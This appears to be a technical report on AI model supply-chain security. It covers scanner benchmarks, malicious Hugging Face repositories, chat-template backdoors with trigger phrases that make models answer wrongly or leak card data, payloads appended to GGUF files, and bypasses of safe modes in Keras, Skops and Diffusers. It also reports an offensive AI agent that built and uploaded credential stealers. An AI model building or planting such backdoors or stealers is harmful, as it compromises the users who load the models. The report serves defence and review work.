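| ModelAudit | 70 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 5 / 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Fickling | 60 / 0 / 10 | 50 / 0 / 15 | 81.5% | 71% |

ModelScan has a perfect F1 score because every verdict it gave was correct, but it gave a verdict on only 67 of the 135 families. If the malicious files without a verdict are counted as missed, its recall falls from 100% to 31%. ModelAudit gave a verdict on every family and flagged all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones, so an organisation that blocked everything it flags would be able to load very little.

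How a user handles undecided files can matter more than the scores. In this benchmark, a company that blocked every file ModelScan had not cleared would stop all 70 malicious families but also block 20 harmless ones, a much better result than it would get from ModelAudit. If the company let undecided files through, 48 malicious families would get in.

Using more scanners did not help here. Flagging a family if any of the three scanners flagged it gave the same totals as using ModelAudit alone. But a second scanner can still be a useful backup, since ModelAudit and Fickling caught all 48 malicious families that ModelScan left undecided.

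The benchmark is less informative about how the scanners would perform on a hub. All of its files are synthetic, and just over half of the 135 scored families are malicious. Most of the harmless families store custom objects in a way that a cautious scanner will almost certainly flag. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such a warning may be useful, because the file uses a feature that could run code even if this one does no harm. In a test by Ali and Case on real files, ModelAudit wrongly flagged 91 of 252, or 36%, compared with 92% in the benchmark.

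### Tests with real files

Those 252 harmless files are the ones that Kellas and colleagues collected to test PickleBall. They come from 16 libraries and had at least 100 monthly downloads each. The researchers also assembled 84 malicious files, 82 of which two earlier scanning efforts had found on Hugging Face. They made the other two themselves. Ali and Case ran several tools on the whole collection, with these results:

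| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 88.3% |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 85.7% |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 76.7% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 71.8% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 63.8% |

The collection resembles real uploads much more than synthetic files do, but scanners had already found almost all the files in its malicious half, so few of them are hard to detect. Many also do very little. Of the 37 that ModelShield missed, 16 only print a message and 4 only write a file to an unimportant location. Others failed to run, or needed Windows or missing software. One had no malicious content, as two other teams also concluded.

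Digregorio and colleagues relabeled 21 of the 80 malicious files as harmless because their definition of malicious requires an attempt to compromise the user's system. MOAT made no mistakes on this collection under their labels, but missed those 21 files under the original ones. Both definitions are reasonable. A hub may want to remove any file that runs unexpected code, even if it only prints a greeting, while a company investigating an incident needs to know whether anything harmful happened.

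The new benchmark by Qin and colleagues is larger, with 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO classified every file, caught all 92 malicious ones, and wrongly flagged about 7 harmless ones per run. Its F1 score was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for ModelScan, the best existing scanner in the test. ModelScan's score covers only the 833 files it could read, so the real gap is probably wider.

This result calls for some caution. The researchers who built DITTO also built the benchmark, and 83 of the 92 malicious files come from the PickleBall collection and share its problems. The researchers constructed the other 9, mostly by following published attacks. The harmless files are all real, but many are in the benchmark because the hub had failed to scan them or had flagged them. This selection is good for testing a scanner on difficult files, but it does not show how many warnings an average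 upload would cause.

Results vary a good deal even with the same tool and much the same files. PickleScan's false-positive rate in the DITTO benchmark was 28.7%, or about 272 files. Of these, 177 came from the researchers' own collection and about 95 from the PickleBall files, where Ali and Case counted only 16. The likely reason for the difference is that one team counted PickleScan's warnings about unknown names and the other did not.

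The difference is even larger for Fickling. Ali and Case report that it caught 2 of the 84 malicious files and flagged every harmless one, partly because it could not parse PyTorch's archives. Digregorio and colleagues, who used an older version and may have tested its protected loading mode, report that it missed no malicious files and flagged 96 harmless ones. A single accuracy figure for a scanner means very little without the version, the settings, and how the testers treated files it could not read.

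The most worrying result is that ModelScan and PickleScan missed many of the malicious models among recent uploads. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope (a Chinese hub) between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield detected it. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 models, compared with 89% of the older collection, and PickleScan caught 56%, compared with 94%. ModelAudit caught 93% of the 41 and Fickling 80%.

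This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 models could not include any that ModelShield missed. It still shows that ModelScan and PickleScan do much worse on new files than on known ones. Digregorio and colleagues suggest this is because the older files have been public for some time and scanner makers have updated their lists to cover them.

### When malicious files are rare

About 9% of the files in the DITTO benchmark are malicious. The share on a hub is far smaller, so a scanner with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger proportion of the files it flags there.

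Suppose a hypothetical hub has 1,000,000 pickle files, of which 300 are malicious. A scanner that catches all 300 and has DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% will also flag about 7,000 of the 999,700 harmless files. Only 300 of the roughly 7,300 warnings are real, so precision is about 4%. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each warning, checking them all takes over 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. The scanner's F1 falls to about 0.08, although it judges each file as well as it did in the benchmark.

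A scanner with a false-positive rate of 25% would produce about 250,000 warnings, and a reviewer would open more than 800 files for each malicious one. People who see that many false warnings will probably start to ignore them. For half of the warnings to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.03%.

The invented share of 3 in 10,000 may be close to the real one. MOAT flagged 23 of the 77,974 files it could analyse, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. ModelShield's 41 of 145,000 is almost the same proportion. The three-month monitoring that found 91 malicious models covered more than 705,000, according to Ali and Case, so its share was a little over 1 in 10,000. These counts include only what a tool found, so the true shares could be higher.

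MOAT's result is also the best evidence that a scanner can have a low enough false-positive rate for a hub. If a scanner flags none of *n* harmless files, and those files are a fair sample, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless files, so its true rate could be as high as 1.2%, or about 12,000 false warnings on the invented hub. MOAT flagged none of nearly 78,000, so its upper limit is about 40 false warnings. Nobody knows how many malicious files MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged.

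This also affects which scanner a hub should prefer. PickleScan has the highest F1 in Ali and Case's test, well ahead of ModelShield. On the invented hub, PickleScan would catch about 280 of the 300 malicious files and raise about 63,000 false warnings. ModelShield would catch only about 170, but reviewers could probably read all of its warnings. A hub could also run PickleScan on everything and ModelShield on whatever PickleScan flags. At 12.3 seconds per file, the ModelShield scans would take one machine about nine days. But ModelShield would never scan the files that PickleScan clears, and PickleScan cleared 44% of the malicious models in the recent uploads.

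## Reviewing configuration files, bundled code and chat templates

On 24 November 2026, a Hugging Face account published a model repository, `mistral-7b-utterance`, containing Python code that stole passwords and keys from the machine that loaded it. The repository had no weights, so no weight scanner could have caught it. JFrog discovered it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

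This repository would have been unsafe even with sound weights, because a library can run the Python code before it reads any weights. A chat template can also do harm by changing the text that the model receives, and a GGUF file can carry a hidden program after its weights. Except for the hidden program, all of this is ordinary text, which is much easier to review than billions of numbers.

### How a configuration file leads to running code

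Besides the model's settings, `config.json` can contain an `auto_map` entry, which links parts of the model to Python classes in the repository. For example, if the entry pairs `AutoModel` with `custom_model.CustomModel`, Transformers imports `custom_model.py` and builds the model from its `CustomModel` class.

When Python imports a file, it runs every statement that is not inside a function. The author's code can therefore run before the library has built anything.

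Transformers runs a model's bundled code only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The setting is off by default, and a model that depends on its own code will then fail to load, assuming the check itself has no bugs. Turning the setting on gives the code full access, with no option to, for example, let it define layers but not connect to the network.

The setting also does not affect chat templates, pickle files, or scripts that users run themselves. A fake OpenAI repository relied on such a script, `loader.py`, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

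### What to read before granting permission

A reviewer should first check whether the model needs its own code. Transformers has long supported the Llama and Mistral architectures, and a fine-tuned Llama has the same architecture as the original. The account that published `mistral-7b-utterance` had uploaded another credential stealer, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, five hours earlier. If either had been the model its name suggested, it would not have needed remote code, so a careful user could have refused to let that code run without reading any Python. Some legitimate repositories still contain code from before Transformers supported their architecture, but users can usually load those models without it.

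If the model does need its own code, the reviewer has to find every file listed under `auto_map` in the model and tokenizer configurations, and then every file those files import. Ordinary model code defines layers and does arithmetic on tensors. Code that starts other programs, opens network connections, reads environment variables or decodes long strings needs a good explanation.

Both stealers would have failed this test. Their code read environment variables, where servers often keep passwords, and looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Restricting servers to contacting only Hugging Face would not have stopped the upload, so ThreatRoundup recommends letting them download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

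Reading unfamiliar code is also safer than running it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive hacking and running on GPT-5.4, had written, uploaded and tested the models. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent's test sent the agent's own API key and database password to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person who was directing the agent.

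Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen data from a real victim. Two were the stealers, nine were malformed repositories that tested how a tokenizer loader behaved, and the last two, `loot` and `lootrepo`, were apparently there to receive stolen data.

Hugging Face showed no warning for the second model. The first model had included two malicious pickle files that duplicated the Python code. The second model omitted them, so pickle scanners had nothing to find, but any user who had turned on `trust_remote_code` was just as exposed.

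### What a chat template does

A chat template joins a conversation into one text, marks each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and adds a final marker where the model should begin its reply. The system message holds standing instructions from whoever runs the application, and developers train models to give it priority over what users write.

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations. Legitimate templates need these features to handle tools, images and different reasoning modes, and some are hundreds of lines long.

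Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, show that fewer than ten added lines can turn a template into a backdoor. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, the altered template produces:

- the attacker's instruction followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase
- *T*(*m*) in every other case.

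Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so a tester who chats with it will notice nothing. Comparing the weights with the original won't reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker has not changed them. But a reviewer can read both the trigger and the instruction in the template, which isn't possible when a backdoor is in the weights.

The trigger may look ordinary. In one demonstration, it was activated when the latest message to a web-browsing agent contained "Card Number" and "CVV", which happens whenever the agent reaches a payment form. In all four trials, the agent sent the invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

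### Measured effects on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In another, it was to include a web address chosen by the attacker, whether visibly, in a hidden comment, or in encoded form.

| Hidden instruction | Measure | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template and trigger: mean | Altered template and trigger: range across models |
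|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wrongly | Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% | 0.2% to 67.6% |
| Include a visible address | Replies with the address | 0% | 90% | 39% to 100% |
| Include a hidden address | Replies with the address | 0% | 81% | 50% to 100% |
| Include an encoded address | Replies with the address | 0% | 67% | 0% to 100% |

The researchers also tested the trigger with a clean template, and the altered template without the trigger. Neither combination made a model include the address, and accuracy changed by only about two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that Tesla moved to the United States in 1884 changed the year to 1881.

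The effect varied between models. When triggered, Llama-3.1-70B got almost every question wrong, while Qwen3-4B still got about two thirds right. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but note that their study does not establish the cause.

The study also covers four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Only three of the 18 models ran on all four. In all twelve combinations of these models and engines, accuracy fell below 10% when the trigger was present. This is expected, since each engine applies the same template before the model receives any input.

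Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, did little to stop the attack because they apply to incoming content and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On one benchmark, a defence cut the attack's success against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its normal tasks.

Some of the researchers work at Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in this kind of threat. They released their code and raw results, so others can check the numbers.

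### Why file scanners pass an altered template

The same team uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face and reports that the hub's scanners raised no warnings. The evidence is a screenshot of one model, a version of Phi-4, taken after its scan had finished. The team then removed the models.

The scanners checked for known malware, dangerous pickle calls and exploits in model formats. A chat template is text stored in the file's settings, and the altered templates used only ordinary conditions and loops.

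Some templates attack the computer directly by breaking out of the template engine to run Python. A flaw in the llama-cpp-python library, CVE-2024-34359, allowed this until its developers fixed it in 2024 by restricting what templates can do. A template in `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` attempted the same kind of escape. The Transformers library blocks it, but ThreatRoundup warns that servers using plain Jinja do not.

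A scanner can search for the code such an escape needs, but a backdoor in a template can work without one. The harm comes from the meaning of an instruction, so a program that checks only for dangerous code has little basis for distinguishing "answer incorrectly" from "answer in French".

Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

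Pillar Security (2025) warned that an attacker can make the hub's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Reviewers should therefore read the template from the downloaded file.

### Comparing a template with the publisher's original

In a GGUF file, the chat template is in a field named `tokenizer.chat_template`. In other repositories, it is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. The reviewer extracts the template, gets the original from the publisher's repository, and compares their hashes. If the hashes differ, a line-by-line comparison shows what changed. Fogel and colleagues released a small tool that does this for two GGUF files and can run automatically before a company deploys a model.

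Finding the right original can take some work. Developers typically release full-precision weights and leave others to make the GGUF versions, so the reviewer has to look in a different repository. The model's name may also be misleading. One account described below published the same Qwen3 1.7B file under three names, including `qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored`.

The larger problem is that many differences are harmless. Companies add their own system prompts, adjust the markers or insert safety rules, and the comparison flags all of these changes. The researchers therefore consider the comparison impractical at scale.

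A hub may be able to review every chat template by hand. In April 2026, about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files contained 3,130 distinct templates. At 20 minutes each, one person could read them all in about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. After that, the hub would need to read only new ones. A company that uses a dozen models could finish in an afternoon, although a reader in a hurry might well miss a carefully disguised instruction.

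The researchers suggest searching for files that combine a loop over the messages, a condition that looks for a specific phrase in the user's message, and an instruction that depends on that condition. This search would have caught the two altered files they checked, but they leave open whether it would work across a whole hub. An attacker could also evade it by encoding the trigger phrase or splitting the condition into parts.

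The pattern may also miss a template that has no trigger. In *BadTemplate* (2026), another study of this kind of attack, the attacker uses the template to add an instruction to the system prompt, without training the model. Comparing the template with the original would show the added instruction whether or not it had a trigger.

Users can also avoid the problem by supplying their own template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends using `--chat-template-file` to load a reviewed template instead of the one embedded in the model.

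### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün on the site Malspark scanned Hugging Face for models that used these methods. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

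Two came from an account named Mir2k and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program after its last block of weights, in a part that runtimes never read. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. On 26 November, the account replaced both templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool, the command extracted and started the hidden program.

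The other three came from the account timdedid and contained no hidden program. When a user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This would work only if the model was part of an agent with command-line access. Nobody has recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in the title is an overstatement. Düzgün acknowledges that the hub counts downloads rather than people, and a download alone did not infect anyone. Most of the Mir2k downloads may also have come before the account changed the templates. Those users would have had the hidden program on their disks, but nothing would have prompted them to run it.

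A file-length check easily finds a program appended to a GGUF file. The file lists the position and size of every block of weights, so a tool can calculate where the last block ends and check whether the file continues past that point. Scanning only the last few kilobytes is not enough, because one of the Mir2k files had about half a megabyte of filler after the program. The other file held a compressed copy of the program with no recognisable signature. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

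It is less clear what the scan checked in repositories without GGUF files. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's tools read 572,184 chat templates, about three times the number of GGUF repositories counted in April. This suggests that the scan included templates from other kinds of repositories, but it is not certain, because one repository often has several GGUF files, each with its own template. Neither of the two methods that the scan looked for involves Python code or pickle files, so "3.27 million repositories scanned" does not mean that all of those repositories were found to be safe.

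Nobody appears to have confirmed the results independently. News reports such as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) repeat Düzgün's findings without describing any new analysis. The reports also differ on some details. ThreatRoundup dates Mir2k's repositories to 22 November, while Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the first upload to 14 November.

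All five models were still online on 27 November. 黃, a journalist at the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had removed them by 29 November, by which time they had 2,807 downloads. This is probably right, but it does not come from a Hugging Face statement, and 黃 also describes Mir2k's first uploads as completely clean, which contradicts Düzgün.

The scan's figure of five is certainly not the total number of malicious models on the hub. The scan ran two days after Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX agent's repositories, and it was not designed to find that kind of attack. Ali and Case's scanner had found 41 malicious models among about six weeks of uploads that spring. Counts differ even for templates alone. *Canary*, a self-published and undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. Nobody seems to have checked that figure either, and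 the gap could come from different dates or definitions of "malicious".

### Which check would have caught each case

In the table, we assume the reviewer carries out each check properly. The last column shows whether pinning the repository to one version would have helped.

| Case | Reading the code | Comparing the template | Checking the file length | Pinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` | Yes | Yes, it contained an attempted escape | No | No |
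| `mistral-7b-utterance` | Yes | No known change to find | No, it had no weights | No |
| Mir2k before 26 November | No | No, the template was still clean | Yes | Would have blocked the later template |
| Mir2k from 26 November | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the user had pinned an earlier version |
| timdedid | No | Yes | No | No, unless a clean version existed |
| Fogel and colleagues' test models | No | Yes | No | No |

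Reading the code and comparing templates would together have caught everything except the early Mir2k files, which needed a length check. The length check also takes the least effort of the three, because a program can do it without anyone having to judge what the extra data is for.

Pinning keeps a publisher's later changes from reaching someone who has already reviewed a model, though it doesn't detect anything. For example, a Mir2k user who reviewed only the template on 25 November would have correctly approved it, but would have received the altered template a day later if they kept downloading the latest version. Pinning would have protected them from that change, but the hidden program would have stayed on their disk.

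A pinned version also misses fixes, so the reviewer has to check updates from time to time. This takes less work than the first review because only the files that the hub's history shows as changed need checking. The pin should point to a specific commit, since a publisher can move a branch or tag to different files. For copies from outside the hub, such as the version of timdedid's model on Ollama, users can record the hash of the reviewed file and check each new download against it.

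## Auditing the shared libraries that load and run models

Even after a user has reviewed and pinned a model, a bug in the shared library that loads it can undo that work. For instance, the permission setting for remote code does not protect users if the library checks it at the wrong time. This happened in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio.

### How one fault reaches many users

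When llama.cpp opens a GGUF file, it first reads a header that gives the number, types and shapes of the model's weight tensors. It uses these values to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* explains that if the code does not check these values against the actual length of the data, a false one can make the program read or write outside the reserved memory. Every GGUF model goes through the same kind of code, so a single malicious file may work against anyone who opens it with an unpatched version, whatever models they normally use.

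Attackers can exploit faults in a runtime's server without a malicious file. vLLM can require a key from anyone who sends it requests, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), attackers could bypass this check in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. The fault came from the trust between vLLM's web components, so it did not depend on which model was running.

Flaws also spread between libraries. PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only`, had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even with the mode switched on. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050122* (2026) lists it as a vulnerability in vLLM, which uses PyTorch. Sometimes developers copy a flaw along with the code around it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the firm Oligo Security traced flaws in several runtimes, including vLLM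 and SGLang, to the same unsafe use of pickle to unpack messages that arrived over a network. Copied flaws like this need a separate fix in each project.

### Five ways to look for faults

From late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, reviewed 25 popular open-source AI projects and spent four hours reading the code of each. They present this as a demonstration of what the bare minimum of effort can find. Most reviews take longer, and reviewers can choose from several methods:

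| Method | What the reviewer starts with | What comes out | Usual scope | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | Source code and a list of inputs that strangers control | Suspected faults, ideally with a working exploit | One feature or library | Four hours per project at Ada Logics |
| Fuzzing | A small program that calls the parser, and sample files | Malformed inputs that crash the parser | Parsers, especially in C and C++ | Setup time, then mostly computer time |
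| Bug bounty | Rules and an offer of payment | Reports from outsiders, which somebody has to check | Whatever the rules include | A payment for each accepted report |
| Commissioned audit | One version of the code, its documentation and a fixed number of days | A written report, often with a later check of the repairs | Agreed in advance | Two person-weeks for safetensors |
| AI search | Source code, often with a fuzzer | Suspected faults and sometimes patches | Can cover many projects | Computer time, and maintainers' time for checking |

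Manual review is good for finding logic errors. The reviewer traces each attacker-controlled value through the code, looking for places where the program uses it without a proper check. The Keras exploit that passed off `subprocess.run` as a layer relied on an error of this kind. Keras did not crash when it loaded the file, so a tool that detects only crashes would probably have missed the error.

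Fuzzing is better at finding memory errors. A fuzzer alters some bytes of a valid file, gives the file to the parser and checks whether the parser crashes. It may do this millions of times, and a good fuzzer makes further changes to the files that reached new parts of the code. Korczynski and Korczynski set up fuzzing for one project they do not name and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a service that keeps fuzzing open-source software as it changes. Their tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. Only two of the 25 projects already had fuzz tests, and neither ran them continuously.

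Bug bounties attract reviewers a project could not hire, but they depend on the judgment of whoever reviews the reports. In February 2024, someone reported to huntr, Protect AI's bounty programme, that Keras could run code from `.npz` files, a rarely used format for weights. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the programme appears to have rejected the report. The Keras developers fixed the problem in January 2025, without an advisory or an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Hugging Face also runs a bounty programme, which it describes as robust.

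### The six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops both had features meant to protect users against malicious files. Keras's safe mode blocks Lambda layers that contain Python code. Skops lists any object types in a file that are not already trusted, and loads the file only if the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues read the code and found three ways around each library's protection.

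| Library | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Accepted any function on the user's machine as a layer | Version 3.9 limits imports to trusted modules |
| Keras | Let a Lambda layer call Keras's own functions | Keras accepts only its own savable objects and blocks some internal functions |
| Keras | Ignored safe mode for older HDF5 files, without a warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to them |
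| Skops | Checked an object's type, but not which part of the object the file asked for | Version 0.12.0 checks the type against the real object and shows the user the requested part |
| Skops | Checked a function's full name but used only the last part | Version 0.12.0 accepts only functions from the intended module |
| Skops | Opened some files with joblib, which can run code | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's permission |

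In the second Skops flaw, a malicious file could refer to `sklearn.SGDRegressor.call`, which looks like part of an ordinary scikit-learn model. Skops showed the user this name for approval, but when it loaded the file, it ignored everything before the last dot and looked up `call` in Python's `operator` module. `operator.call` runs any function it receives, so even a careful user could approve an attack after checking the name.

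The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. Version 3.9 allowed imports mainly from Keras itself, so the researchers looked for useful functions there. Their file turned off safe mode by using a Lambda layer to call the function that changes Keras's global settings. It could then call Keras's loading function to open a second model without protection. A researcher at JFrog independently reported a related trick that downloads files, which has its own catalogue number.

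The last flaw in each library came from support for an older way of storing models. Keras accepted the user's safe-mode setting but never passed it to the code that reads HDF5 files. In Skops, the tool for writing model descriptions switched to joblib if a file was not a ZIP archive, whatever the file's name.

### Whether safe mode is a security boundary

Developers call a protection a security boundary if they promise to treat any way around it as a vulnerability. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary because it considered the mode too unreliable. The team also suggested that "safe mode" might be a poor name, and said it did not speak for the Keras developers.

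One Google team had declined to fix the flaw, but the Keras developers accepted the report and fixed it. Google, which assigns CVE numbers for Keras, then registered the flaw as CVE-2025-9905.

Google's technical argument is strong because a Python library contains many functions, and a loader that builds objects from names in a file may always leave one of them open to misuse. The second Keras flaw is good evidence, since researchers found it as soon as they tested the fix for the first.

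Users can judge Keras's safe mode only by its name and documentation. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 44 of 53 people worried about code execution when they saw a Keras script with safe mode off, and only 8 did when it was on. If the setting persuades people to load files from strangers, refusing to fix it leaves them in danger. The Keras developers were therefore right to fix the flaw, but Google's warning still applies, and anyone who loads an unknown model should do so in an isolated environment.

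A fix also helps only the users who install it. Keras 3.9, released on 5 March 2025, was the most downloaded version over the next three weeks, but the second and third most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

### A check at the wrong moment in Diffusers

Some models for Diffusers come with their own pipeline, which is Python code that connects the parts of an image generator. The library should run this code only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain how it loaded a model before the repair:

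1. It fetched the configuration file and checked whether the repository asked for custom code. If so, and the user had not given permission, it stopped.
2. It downloaded the rest of the repository.
3. It read the configuration again from the user's disk, worked out which pipeline to use, and imported that code.

The library checked permission only in the first step but ran the code in the third. An attacker could bypass the check by making the third step load code that the first had not detected.

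The simplest way was to name a file `None.py`. If the user did not request a custom pipeline, the setting had Python's empty value, `None`. The first step handled this value correctly and detected no custom code, but the third step put it into a file name and searched for `None.py`. The attacker's file could also supply the standard pipeline, so the model would work normally after the malicious code ran. This flaw is CVE-2026-44827, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

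Another attack relied on timing. The first two steps were separate requests to the hub, and by default each fetched the repository's latest version. An attacker who changed the configuration between them could add code after the check. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, so the attacker could not choose a victim. In a popular repository, though, a publisher could repeatedly make and reverse the change until it fell between the two requests for some downloads. The attack, CVE-2026-45804, has a lower severity of 7.5. Pinning a commit should prevent it, because both requests then fetch the same version, but pinning does not help if the chosen commit already contains `None.py`.

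A GitHub user named Vancir reported three more variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. One took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, and the check covered only the first repository. The other two involved models already on the user's disk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the library then skipped the download function, which contained the check.

Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, reported the two flaws they found to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. By their account, Hugging Face released the repaired version, 0.38.0, 42 days later, on 30 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives the date as 1 May, perhaps only because of time zones. The new version checks permission where the library imports code, so every route has to pass the check.

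Public warnings came later. GitLab's advisory on Vancir's variants is dated 7 May, and the entry for `None.py` followed on 14 May. Zaban and Shani date the entry for the timing flaw to 20 May, but OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives 15 July. Zaban and Shani published their full account on 27 July. The Hacker News reports the maintainers' advice for people who cannot update, which includes searching local copies of models for unexpected Python files.

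Transformers has a related flaw that affects users who have already permitted remote code. Some of its loading routes record the repository's commit but then fetch the Python file from the latest commit, so a publisher could replace reviewed code in between. The library prints a warning about the new file but still runs it. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, but Zaban and Shani give no date for a fix. Users can avoid it by pinning the code to a commit, as the warning recommends.

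### The safetensors audit of 2023

In early 2023, Hugging Face wanted to replace pickle with safetensors as the default model format, mainly for security. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI therefore wanted outside specialists to check safetensors first. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that Hugging Face ordered the audit in collaboration with the other two, while the auditors name EleutherAI as the client.

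*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit by two Trail of Bits consultants, who spent a total of two person-weeks on it from 20 to 24 March. They examined one commit, 5c1d366, of the Rust library and the code that connects it to Python. They read the code by hand, ran tools that look for common mistakes and outdated dependencies, and wrote tests to check that saved data came back unchanged.

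The auditors reported ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. They found no way for a safetensors file to run code when the library loaded it. They rated the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic, handling of untrusted data and documentation as weak.

Most notably, the auditors found that the safetensors library accepted files with extra data added to the end. They used this to create files that were valid in two formats at once. One program might read such a file as a harmless safetensors model, while another read it as a Keras model with a backdoor. Hugging Face fixed this fault, and the library now rejects files with extra data.

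On 26 April, the auditors checked the fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had fixed the tenth, which concerned empty blocks of weights, but reversed the change because PyTorch produces models that contain them. It resolved two of the nine by improving the documentation alone. Another of the nine concerned a conversion tool that could run code from malicious PyTorch files, and Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

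The announcement's headline, that safetensors "is safe", is stronger than the audit supports. The auditors warned that their time was limited and that readers should not treat the findings as complete. EleutherAI acknowledges later in the announcement that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. Still, the result is reassuring because the library is small and the auditors looked directly for ways to run code.

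The audit does not cover code written after that commit, or Hugging Face's online service for converting other formats to safetensors. The security company HiddenLayer examined that service in *Silent Sabotage*. The safetensors library has since become a PyTorch Foundation project, according to SecurityBrief US.

### Later audits

| Component | Reviewer and date | Client or funder | Scope | Findings |
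|---|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Trail of Bits, March 2023 | EleutherAI, with Hugging Face and Stability AI | The library and its Python connection | 10, none of high severity |
| safetensors, Transformers, Diffusers, llama.cpp and Ollama | Ada Logics, from late 2024 | Alpha-Omega | Four hours of code reading each, and development practices | 10 AI-specific flaws across 25 projects |
| PyTorch ExecuTorch | Trail of Bits, January and February 2026 | OSTIF, with Alpha-Omega | Reading of model files and the C++ runtime | 42, including 8 of high severity |

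The Ada Logics review covers the most libraries, but it provides little evidence about any one of them. Korczynski and Korczynski do not say which projects had the ten flaws, or which versions they read. Diffusers was among the 25 projects, for example, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers noticed anything wrong with its permission check. The reviewers also concentrated on problems specific to AI applications, such as an attacker's text reaching a model as if it were a system message.

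Their figures on development practices are more informative. Of the 25 projects, 19 ran no automatic security analysis of their code, and 16 had no published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. None reviewed every change before accepting it.

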